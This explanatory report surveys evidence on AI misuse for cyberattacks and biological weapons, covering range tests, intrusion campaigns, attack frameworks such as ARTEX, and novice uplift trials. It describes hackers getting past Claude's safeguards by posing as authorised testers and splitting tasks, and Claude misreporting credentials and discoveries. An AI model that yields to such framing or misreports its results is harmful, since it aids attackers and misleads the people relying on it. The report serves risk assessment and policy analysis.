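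Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Six successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and three successes with a rate from about 7% to 65%. These ranges overlap, so the newer version of Mythos Preview may not be as far ahead of GPT-5.5 as it appears in the table. A small difference in reliability at each step could also produce the gap. If the steps were independent, a model that succeeded at 96.3% of them would finish 30% of its attacks, and one that succeeded at 98.4% would finish 60%.

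Later in 2026, UK AISI ran the same range with open-weight models. The best of them, GLM-5.2, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A full-length run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. The models' safeguards barely hindered the testing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a puzzle, the testers asked again. Across puzzles and ranges, UK AISI put the open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. But neither open-weight model matched Mythos Preview, and UK AISI cautions that future ones may not repeat Mythos Preview's jump in capability on the same schedule.

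The Last Ones is easier than a real attack in several ways. The agent starts with access to the network, which has no active defenders and lacks common security tools, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview, once it has access, can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, but that the test cannot show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Many real organisations are small and weakly defended, so the first finding is serious.

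### When a person does the hacking

A model that can attack a network by itself does not necessarily turn a beginner into a capable hacker. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, commissioned by UK AISI, that gave hacking challenges to 157 people who were not expert hackers. Half of them could use AI models. Access to AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed a whole attack. On the two harder attacks, almost everyone failed, with or without AI.

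There were signs that novices benefited more than people with technical experience. On the easiest attack, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for the experienced group. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, although that result was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came on the first few questions, which suggests that the models helped beginners get started more than they helped them finish. Refusals slowed people down. Half of those with AI access had a request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups.

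This trial is the best evidence that the danger from novices is modest, but it tested older models. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used systems such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, all released before Mythos Preview. It also tested models only as helpers, not as agents that run the attack themselves. A companion study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), compared agents with people and reached the much more worrying conclusion in its title. It suggests that undefended test systems are now too easy for agents and that future tests probably need active defenders.

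### Networks with defences

In September 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models, nine American and nine Chinese, attack a corporate network with security sensors. Each model issued commands from its own computer, without the supporting software that agents usually have, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen combined progress through the attack with results from a test of finding flaws into a score, relying on network records instead of the models' own accounts.

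Mythos was the only model to complete every task. Given a stolen employee login, it took administrator control of the network on every attempt. Three other models also took full control when they started with a login, but only Mythos broke in from outside without one. Mythos scored 80, and the runner-up, Grok-4.5, scored 49.

The ranking depended heavily on the models being tested without supporting software. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, but it rivalled Mythos after Booz Allen gave it a harness, which is software that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task. This supports AISLE's claim that the surrounding system can matter more than the model. It also means that testing a model alone could badly underestimate what an attacker with good software could do with it.

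A model can also score low because it refuses to carry out attacks. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) marks some models that would not do so without special authorisation from their provider. Their scores reflect refusals as well as ability, so someone who found a way around the refusals might get much better results.

Mythos did well against a network with sensors, but The Next Web does not describe a security team trying to remove the model from the network. Booz Allen's report gives all nine frontier models a score of zero on a real flaw in a large piece of software that was new to them. It also says Mythos understood the flaw well enough to exploit it, and does not reconcile the two statements. Booz Allen published the index alongside a product for disrupting AI attacks, so it had a commercial reason to present the threat as urgent.

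### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

Defences are central to how OpenAI classifies its models' cyber ability. Its Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for it. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in practice.

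Critical requires success against harder targets with less human help. A model reaches it if it can do either of these things:

- find zero-days of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. Under the framework's definition, OpenAI was claiming that Astra could do at least one of these two things. Either would go well beyond completing The Last Ones, which has no defenders. The label alone does not show which of the two abilities Astra has, how often it succeeds or how much expert help it had in the tests. It also does not show what an ordinary customer could get Astra to do despite its safeguards.

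OpenAI had reasons to be cautious about making this claim, since its own policy requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. But a company may also benefit from a reputation for building the most powerful system. Independent results would help to settle how far to trust the label, though Booz Allen's September comparison did not include Astra.

### Industrial equipment

UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In April the early version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May the newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the attack has only seven steps, and the range has no active defenders.

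In October, Booz Allen reported testing two unnamed frontier models on a mock factory it had built in an isolated laboratory, with real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. It told the models little more than the network's boundaries, and they achieved all eight objectives it had set. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that one run went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes, and that in another test a model took control of the arm and moved it.

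The models also recovered from mistakes. In one test, a model altered the wrong version of the screens that operators use to monitor the plant. When nothing changed, it identified the live version and altered that instead. It then found one computer with open connections to 14 industrial devices, so it could have sent commands to those devices while showing the operators false readings.

The models worked out the layout of an unfamiliar plant on their own, mostly using default passwords and the equipment's own commands. This weakens the argument that intruders will be unable to do physical damage because every site is different. But causing an explosion or poisoning a water supply could be much harder than moving a robotic arm, because an attacker might also have to defeat separate safety systems. Some defences also worked. One controller initially rejected a command to stop, and a local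 setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. People had to approve each exploit and physical action, and the findings are preliminary, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026).

A larger study that month, by the security company Frenos, tested planning instead of hacking. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Frenos told each model its target, goal, existing access and available actions, then used a simulation to check whether the plan would work. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the study included 16,980 tests, made up of 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and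 576 simulated runs.

Three commercial frontier models produced complete attack plans in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of attempts, while three others did so in only 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%, according to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*. Among open-weight models, which people can freely download, the best foreign one reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%. The top commercial models were therefore far ahead of the open-weight models, but the best open-weight model beat half of the commercial ones. The percentages don't show whether the weaker commercial models lacked the ability or refused some of the requests.

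A plan that works in a simulation is only part of an attack, so headlines about a 90% success rate can mislead. Frenos acknowledged that the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. It also said that the study did not show that AI could choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction. But Frenos used a simple harness, and its co-founder Harry Thomas told Axios that a better one might have raised the scores.

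Frenos sells security services, so it benefits if utilities worry more about such attacks. It also did not name the models, which makes it hard for other researchers to repeat the tests or for utilities to know which systems to worry about.

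## What harm have attackers done with AI so far?

By December 2026, attackers had used AI to steal data, extort money and break into government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. No known AI-assisted attack has killed large numbers of people. One theft, from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, exceeded a billion dollars, but how much AI contributed is debatable. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, security firms and governments that publish only part of what they know, so outsiders often cannot tell how much of an attack the AI carried out.

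### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group of hackers it calls GTG-1002, which it believed was working for the Chinese state, had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing authorised tests and by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected login details and sorted stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) describes the campaign as the first known large one with minimal human involvement.

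Claude automated 80–90% of the tactical hacking work, according to press reports collected in OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), and some of the break-ins succeeded. That percentage is easy to misread because an agent that runs hundreds of scans does most of the tasks in an attack, even if the attack would fail without a few human decisions. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

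Security researchers had further doubts. Anthropic did not publish the traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that other defenders could have used to look for the same intruders and check its account. The hackers mostly used common, freely available tools, and they got into only a few of their targets. These are good reasons to doubt that the campaign was as new or as autonomous as the headline figure made it seem, but weaker reasons to doubt that it happened, since Anthropic could see the hackers' sessions with Claude. The dispute matters less now that several governments and companies have reported AI agents doing similar work.

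### Intrusions at infrastructure operators

In January 2026 an AI-assisted attack on a Mexican water utility failed to reach the utility's controls. This fits earlier attacks, in which entering an organisation's office network was much easier than interfering with its machinery. One failure offers little reassurance, though, because the models that Booz Allen tested in October did reach the control equipment in its mock factory, although that laboratory had no defenders.

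Switzerland confirmed its first attacks by AI agents in November. The victims included infrastructure operators in at least two sectors, according to *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, a notice published on 24 November by the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The attackers had got into the victim's systems in every case the agency then knew of. Two days later its director, Florian Schütz, told the broadcaster SRF that there had been five attacks and that four had succeeded. Three of the five targeted infrastructure operators, and two of those three succeeded without causing major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The agency did not explain the difference between the two accounts, but a failed attack may have been reported in between.

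Four successes out of five may overstate how often agents get into the organisations they attack. Some of the victims came forward voluntarily, and a company is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The figures don't show whether the attackers got beyond office computers at the two operators. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers or the victims.

### Frameworks that turn a model into an attacker

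Many of the autumn attacks involved agentic offensive frameworks. These harnesses, like the one that made such a difference in Booz Allen's tests, let agents carry out the steps of an attack. Several are open-source programs for penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its systems to find weak points.

The best known AI attack tool is ARTEX. It can use models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, according to a Washington Post analysis relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. The operator supplies the targets, and the software works out how to reach them. Its developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October after reports of criminal use, but by then others had copies. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026) reports that by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control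 panels exposed on the internet.

On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. In some cases they gained privileged access, which gives an intruder powers like an administrator's, less than three hours after choosing a target. Enikos reports that, according to the FBI, hackers using ARTEX stole the personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another group broke into a cloud backup provider and used its connections to customers to try to enter more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. The FBI's figure does not show how many of these attempts succeeded.

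The agent that attacked French websites, which Google reported that month, was more autonomous. Google's analysts found it on a server the attackers had left exposed, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop*. Called exploit_agent, it used several AI models, some of them running locally, to turn newly announced fixes for popular web applications into attacks. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws without a person involved.

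The server also held data stolen from victims, so this was more than a demonstration. But a comment in one of the server's files described the system as a "pilot". Its apparent targets were French media, entertainment and education websites, which are probably easier to attack than a bank or a power company. A person had built the system and decided what kind of software it should attack.

On 30 November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. Greig also lists breaches in the same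 weeks at the departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, among others, but their timing alone does not show that AI was involved in each of them.

### Old techniques at a new speed

CISA says these frameworks let attackers work faster, hit more organisations and try more ways in, but do not change their techniques or the flaws they target. Other agencies largely agree. Britain's NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and The Hacker News reports that the weaknesses involved are familiar ones, such as default passwords and login details left in published code. In *Swiss cyber chief*, Constantin (2026) quotes Schütz as saying that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw.

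This is good news for organisations that can afford basic security, because the usual precautions still work, but it is less reassuring for everyone else. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems argues that small organisations can no longer count on being overlooked, because an agent can search even their forgotten web pages and old code with little effort. Faster alarms won't fully solve the problem either. Roth points out that an alert can arrive within seconds, while the decision to shut down an important system may take an hour.

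AI can also increase the harm from each attack by carrying out familiar methods faster. In the cases that Italy's computer security response team observed directly, AI agents broke into many systems within a few hours. If a human group needed weeks to do the same, the first victims could warn the rest.

Some evidence contradicts CISA's claim that the targeted flaws are the same. According to Greig, Amazon reported in November that Chinese hackers had apparently used another framework, Cairn, to discover a zero-day while breaking into several Asian universities. If Amazon is right, at least one group has used a framework to find new flaws as well as to exploit old ones faster. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers used in August, up from a monthly average of eight in 2025. The increase is consistent with Amazon's report, but the count does not show how many of the zero-days AI helped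 to find.

The FBI also says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. ARTEX does much of the hacking itself, whereas the British trial in which AI mostly failed to help non-experts complete an attack tested models only as helpers, so the trial does not necessarily contradict the FBI's claim. The FBI has not published an experiment to support that claim, and professional groups use ARTEX too. Greig reports that Microsoft has seen prominent Chinese state-backed hackers using it. It is therefore unclear how many of the new attacks come from beginners and how many from experienced attackers who have become more productive.

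### How fast are attacks increasing?

The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 attacks reported between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

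If reports continue at the same pace, 2026 will end with about 200, two and a half times as many as 2025. The last column may matter more than the total, because many of the early entries are frauds in which a criminal used AI to imitate someone's voice or face, which is weak evidence of hacking ability. By 2026, AI was carrying out part of the attack in nearly half of the reported cases. Across the 289 cases, AI ran the attack on its own in 25 and was semi-autonomous in another 67.

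The database rates the evidence that attackers used AI as confirmed in 146 cases, strong in 110 and only suspected in 33. In confirmed cases, the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator stated that the attackers used AI and had evidence such as recovered prompts. In strong cases, a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. Even a confirmed rating can rest on one organisation's account, as most of the 289 cases do, because only 57 have two or more independent publishers.

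The compilers warn that they count published reports, which differ from what actually happened. Some of the increase probably reflects greater interest, because AI companies now publish regular misuse reports and journalists look for AI in every large breach. Autonomous attacks are also more newsworthy than ordinary ones, which could inflate the 45%. But the database could also understate the harm. Each entry is one operation, so a campaign against thousands of organisations counts the same as a single fake phone call.

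Security firms' workloads are a useful check because a firm can count break-ins without knowing whether AI was involved. In late September there was no sign of a surge in attacks to match the surge in software fixes. That changed in October, which security professionals have nicknamed "Black October". Reuters surveyed 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms, and most reported large increases in breaches (*Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, The Business Times). Many put the rise between 30% and 100% compared with a year earlier or the rest of 2026. Kroll reported a 72% increase on October 2025 and Booz Allen reported 27%, while the Israeli firm Sygnia said attacks had tripled.

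These firms sell protection against such attacks and count incidents in different ways, and frightened customers may ask for help more readily. Kobie (2026) notes in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that not every firm agrees about the surge. Still, a firm that turns away paying customers is probably not inventing the demand. The survey is better evidence that break-ins have risen than that AI caused the whole rise.

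The need for human labor still limits how much attackers can gain from automation. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that when one American company contacted its hackers to give in to their demands, the hackers said they were too busy and told it to wait. They could evidently break in faster than they could collect ransoms.

### Has an attack reached the legal thresholds?

Anthropic's draft federal bill and California's Senate Bill 53 both set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) concludes from leading AI companies' recent incident reports that neither kind of harm had occurred by early November. Those reports cover incidents at the companies, such as attacks by AI agents during testing, so they cannot show whether criminals or governments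 have caused such harm with AI.

The Binance theft is the strongest candidate for serious harm that attackers have done with AI. On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, calls it the biggest hack in cryptocurrency history. Binance has since frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which leaves roughly $3.5 billion. It promised to cover customers' losses, but that only moves the cost to the company.

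Binance's preliminary report describes a months-long campaign, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). In September the attackers posed as recruiters and persuaded an employee to download a coding exercise that infected his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' devices. Nine days later they used one of those engineers' permission to install software on Binance's systems to run a program that made the systems approve their transfers. In four minutes they moved 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five wallets, according to Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack*. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies involvement.

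AI therefore played some part in an attack that cost more than $1 billion, but it is much less clear that the loss depended on what AI can do. The internal tool may have been useful mainly because it could reach other engineers' computers, in which case an ordinary administration program with the same access might have worked just as well. Or the model behind it may have helped the attackers understand Binance's systems and find the right device. The published details do not show which. Senate Bill 53 concerns harm to which a frontier model materially contributes, so applying its definition would require knowing which model the tool used and what that model did.

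Other North Korean attacks suggest that AI tools can be a weak point in the victim's defences, even when they give the attacker no expertise. Google found that in one campaign against cryptocurrency companies, hackers changed Claude Code's settings on victims' systems so that opening it would install a backdoor. Testing a model's hacking ability before release would not reveal this kind of danger.

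The autumn's other attacks may have cost more than a billion dollars in total, but both thresholds apply to single events. Some of the damage came from attempts to avoid attacks. European governments took websites offline on 21 October because of the newly discovered PHP flaws, and TechRadar blames rushed updates for a series of outages that affected banks and US air traffic control. It is hard to say how much of that cost the attackers are responsible for.

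No attack using AI is known to have caused deaths on the scale of the legal threshold. A disaster that killed hundreds of people at once would be hard to miss, but a few deaths from a cyberattack could go unnoticed. Researchers found the excess deaths from hospital ransomware years later by comparing insurance claims, and the victims' families may never have known that an attack played a part. ARTEX's users have targeted healthcare organisations, so a few unrecognised deaths are possible.

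### What would the absence of a catastrophe prove?

Suppose that the Binance theft does not count, so that no AI-assisted attack has yet caused a catastrophe. That would be evidence against the claim that any criminal with a frontier model can already cause one at will. It would say much less about the risk over the next few years, because the most capable tools are so new. ARTEX attacks began in about August. If attacks with such tools caused one catastrophe a year on average, at random times, the chance of seeing none in the four months to the end of November would be:

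chance of no catastrophe = e^(−1 × 4/12) ≈ 0.72

Four months without a catastrophe would therefore be unsurprising even if the danger were serious. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record would rule out only average rates of about nine or more catastrophes a year.

Known harm has been smaller than models' test results might suggest, and there are two main explanations. Attackers may have been slow to adopt AI, in which case models already released could do much more harm as attackers catch up. Or defenders may have failed to notice when attackers used it, which would mean that AI has already done more harm than anyone has recorded.

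Google's reports show attackers adopting AI in stages. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using AI to work more productively on research, deception and malware. By May, the group was describing industrial-scale use, and by November some attackers were letting agents carry out whole stages of an intrusion. The database shows a similar change. Slow adoption explains the period before 2026 well, because AI companies could watch hackers use their models and mostly saw them asking for help with individual tasks.

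Weak detection better explains why some attacks since then may be missing from the record. Lawfare notes that Anthropic caught GTG-1002 only because the hackers used a service that Anthropic monitors. Nobody has similar oversight of a model that runs on an attacker's own computer. Attackers also buy access to stolen AI accounts, which makes it harder for a company to tell who is using its model. Google's analysts would have known much less about exploit_agent if its operators had secured their server. Italy's response team adds that each of an agent's actions can look like normal traffic, and that only the pattern of actions reveals the attack.

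Current frameworks are noisy, however, so defenders should be able to spot many of them. AI's role in an attack is also much more likely to go undetected than a catastrophe itself. The billions in losses from the Binance theft were obvious from the start, but experts quoted the next day in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) said there was no sign of AI. Binance disclosed the use of its internal tool four days later.

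Defenders may also have prevented some harm. Google says that one attacker planned to use an exploit widely, and that its own discovery of the exploit may have prevented this. Nobody can know how much damage the attack would have done, and similar cases could be missing from records of successful attacks.

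## What is the evidence on biological, chemical and other mass-harm misuse?

Frontier models now answer difficult questions about laboratory work better than most experts, but no published experiment has shown that they enable an untrained person to make a biological weapon. Good evidence is harder to get here than in cybersecurity, where researchers can let a model attack a simulated network and see how far it gets. Because researchers can't let anyone make and release a dangerous pathogen, they test parts of the process and then have to judge how much a model's help with one part increases the overall danger.

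### From planning to release

A biological attacker has to plan the attack, acquire materials, produce a pathogen or toxin in usable form, and release it. A chatbot can most obviously help with planning, because much of the relevant information is public but scattered across scientific papers. Acquisition depends more on money, suppliers' checks and avoiding police attention. Production takes equipment and laboratory skill, and the people doing it may infect themselves. Even a working pathogen may not survive release or spread as the attacker intended.

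In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's research on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on the path to a biological attack. An attacker whose experiment fails may also lose weeks of work, whereas an AI agent used for hacking can retry a failed exploit within seconds.

Past biological plots mostly failed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* cites a database of 89 plots in which someone apparently meant to release a biological agent. Only 23 got as far as using one, and none caused 100 or more casualties. This is good evidence that biological attacks are difficult, but weaker evidence about the worst case. An infectious pathogen could spread far beyond the people first exposed, so one successful attack might do more harm than all the earlier attempts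 combined.

AI could help some attackers much more than others. In their research review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) expect lone actors to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting. Organised groups can pool their skills and make better use of the same advice. A state programme already employs experts, so it has less to gain in relative terms, but a modest improvement could matter more in a well-equipped laboratory.

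Much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, which people usually gain through practice and find hard to write down. For instance, a beginner with perfect written instructions may ruin an experiment by missing signs of unhealthy cells that an experienced biologist might see at a glance.

### Tests on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, is designed to measure this practical knowledge more directly than a textbook quiz does. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. Chan and colleagues report that the best model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the virologists, according to METR (2026).

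These scores show a model can give the kind of advice a beginner would otherwise need from a mentor. But the experts who wrote the questions knew which details mattered. A novice may not know how to describe a failed experiment, and may not notice when the model's answer is wrong.

Planning trials address part of this problem by testing people instead of models alone. The table compares five of them.

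| Planning trial | Participants | Result in biology |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | At most a mild improvement, not statistically significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 people in each group | Scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists with PhD-level training | Average score of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without |
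| Amazon, 2026 | 527 non-experts across four kinds of weapon | No material uplift |

The RAND trial is now mainly of historical interest. It used models from summer 2023, the models' refusals hindered participants, and even the plans made with AI had serious flaws. In its own study, OpenAI gave participants a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. Experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, but either gain could have been due to chance.

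Anthropic found a larger effect in 2025. Contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and some could use a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Each group was so small that one or two unusually good participants could have changed the measured effect a lot. In the 2026 trial, experts also scored much higher with AI, but graders did not consider even the best plan fully workable.

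*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports Amazon's study, which is the largest and the least alarming about biology. Participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. They planned an attack by a fictional lone actor with $7,500, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in new plans and in plans that participants revised with the model's help. A finding of "no material uplift" can therefore include some real improvement. The study also tested only one unnamed model, so it does not contradict Anthropic's results with Claude.

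Computer-based biology shows the largest gains. In the trial with 57 novices, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI multiplied accuracy by 4.16. The 95% confidence interval was 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Participants worked on eight sets of problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Nearly 90% of them reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But the novices with AI did worse than the models alone, so their involvement seems to have lowered the scores.

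### What happened in a real laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The models had no safety filters to block dangerous requests.

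The researchers set tasks that used harmless materials but resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the method and choose their own supplies. The main measure of success was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed all three (4 people), compared with 6.6% of the group without it (5 people). This difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also got further through the work, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

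After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. In this model, AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be a modest reduction, no effect, or more than a doubling. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, which is a reason to give it less weight than the main result.

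The trial was also too small for the success rates it found. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Smaller laboratory trials don't resolve the uncertainty. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* asked Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a particular molecule. The group with AI appeared to do somewhat better, but each group had only five people. An Anthropic trial with eight people found no evidence of uplift.

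More than half of the internet-only group, which worked without AI, learned to grow cells, a task that the researchers had expected to be hard for anyone without a teacher. Five of its members completed all the core tasks. This suggests that laboratory inexperience is a weaker barrier than many assume, and that people can sometimes overcome it without AI.

### Would newer models do better?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It focused on choosing which pieces of DNA to join, a step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly because the right pieces were among those they requested. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces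 and a suitable method, and 12 of them succeeded.

Only 29 of the 56 people started with a sound plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Many of the other 27 failed after receiving bad advice, so clumsy laboratory work alone does not explain the trial's result. The reanalysis finds that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. It cannot show how many more people would have succeeded with better advice, because some would still have gone wrong later in the laboratory.

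Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Such trials are slow compared with AI development. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time developers had released several better models. Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million committed by OpenAI and Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports. The lab could presumably afford to repeat the trial.

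### Do the tests measure the ability to cause harm?

Critics argue that AI tests mostly measure knowledge, and that lack of knowledge was never the main obstacle to biological weapons. Even with an excellent answer about a failed experiment, a person still needs equipment, manual skill and the judgement to notice the failure. The laboratory trial supports this argument, since models that outscored virologists on written tests made little difference to whether novices finished the work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because much laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

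Many scientists think existing protections, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders, are sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). Some critics would strengthen this screening instead of testing AI models.

Writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that critics treat several different skills as one barrier. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, and a full procedure in weeks or months, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills.

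The argument is persuasive about how quickly people learn to use laboratory equipment, since hundreds of thousands of people do laboratory work and the trial's novices learned to grow cells faster than expected. But it is less persuasive about carrying out a whole attack. Few of the same novices completed the harder tasks in eight weeks. Their laboratory was already stocked, so the trial did not test acquiring materials or setting up a workplace, and it did not test release either. SecureBio's claim about the simplest routes is hard for outsiders to check, because publishing the details could help an attacker.

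Automation could also weaken the skill barrier. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. Such a robot reduces the manual skill a person needs, but they still have to obtain the robot and its supplies. Commercial laboratories that rent out automated equipment can ask customers what they are making.

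### Trained scientists as users

Most trials study novices because a model that made them dangerous would greatly increase the number of possible attackers. There are fewer trained scientists, but they can recognise bad advice and already know how to work in a laboratory, so a smaller improvement might be enough to make one of them dangerous. No large published laboratory trial has measured how much AI helps trained scientists.

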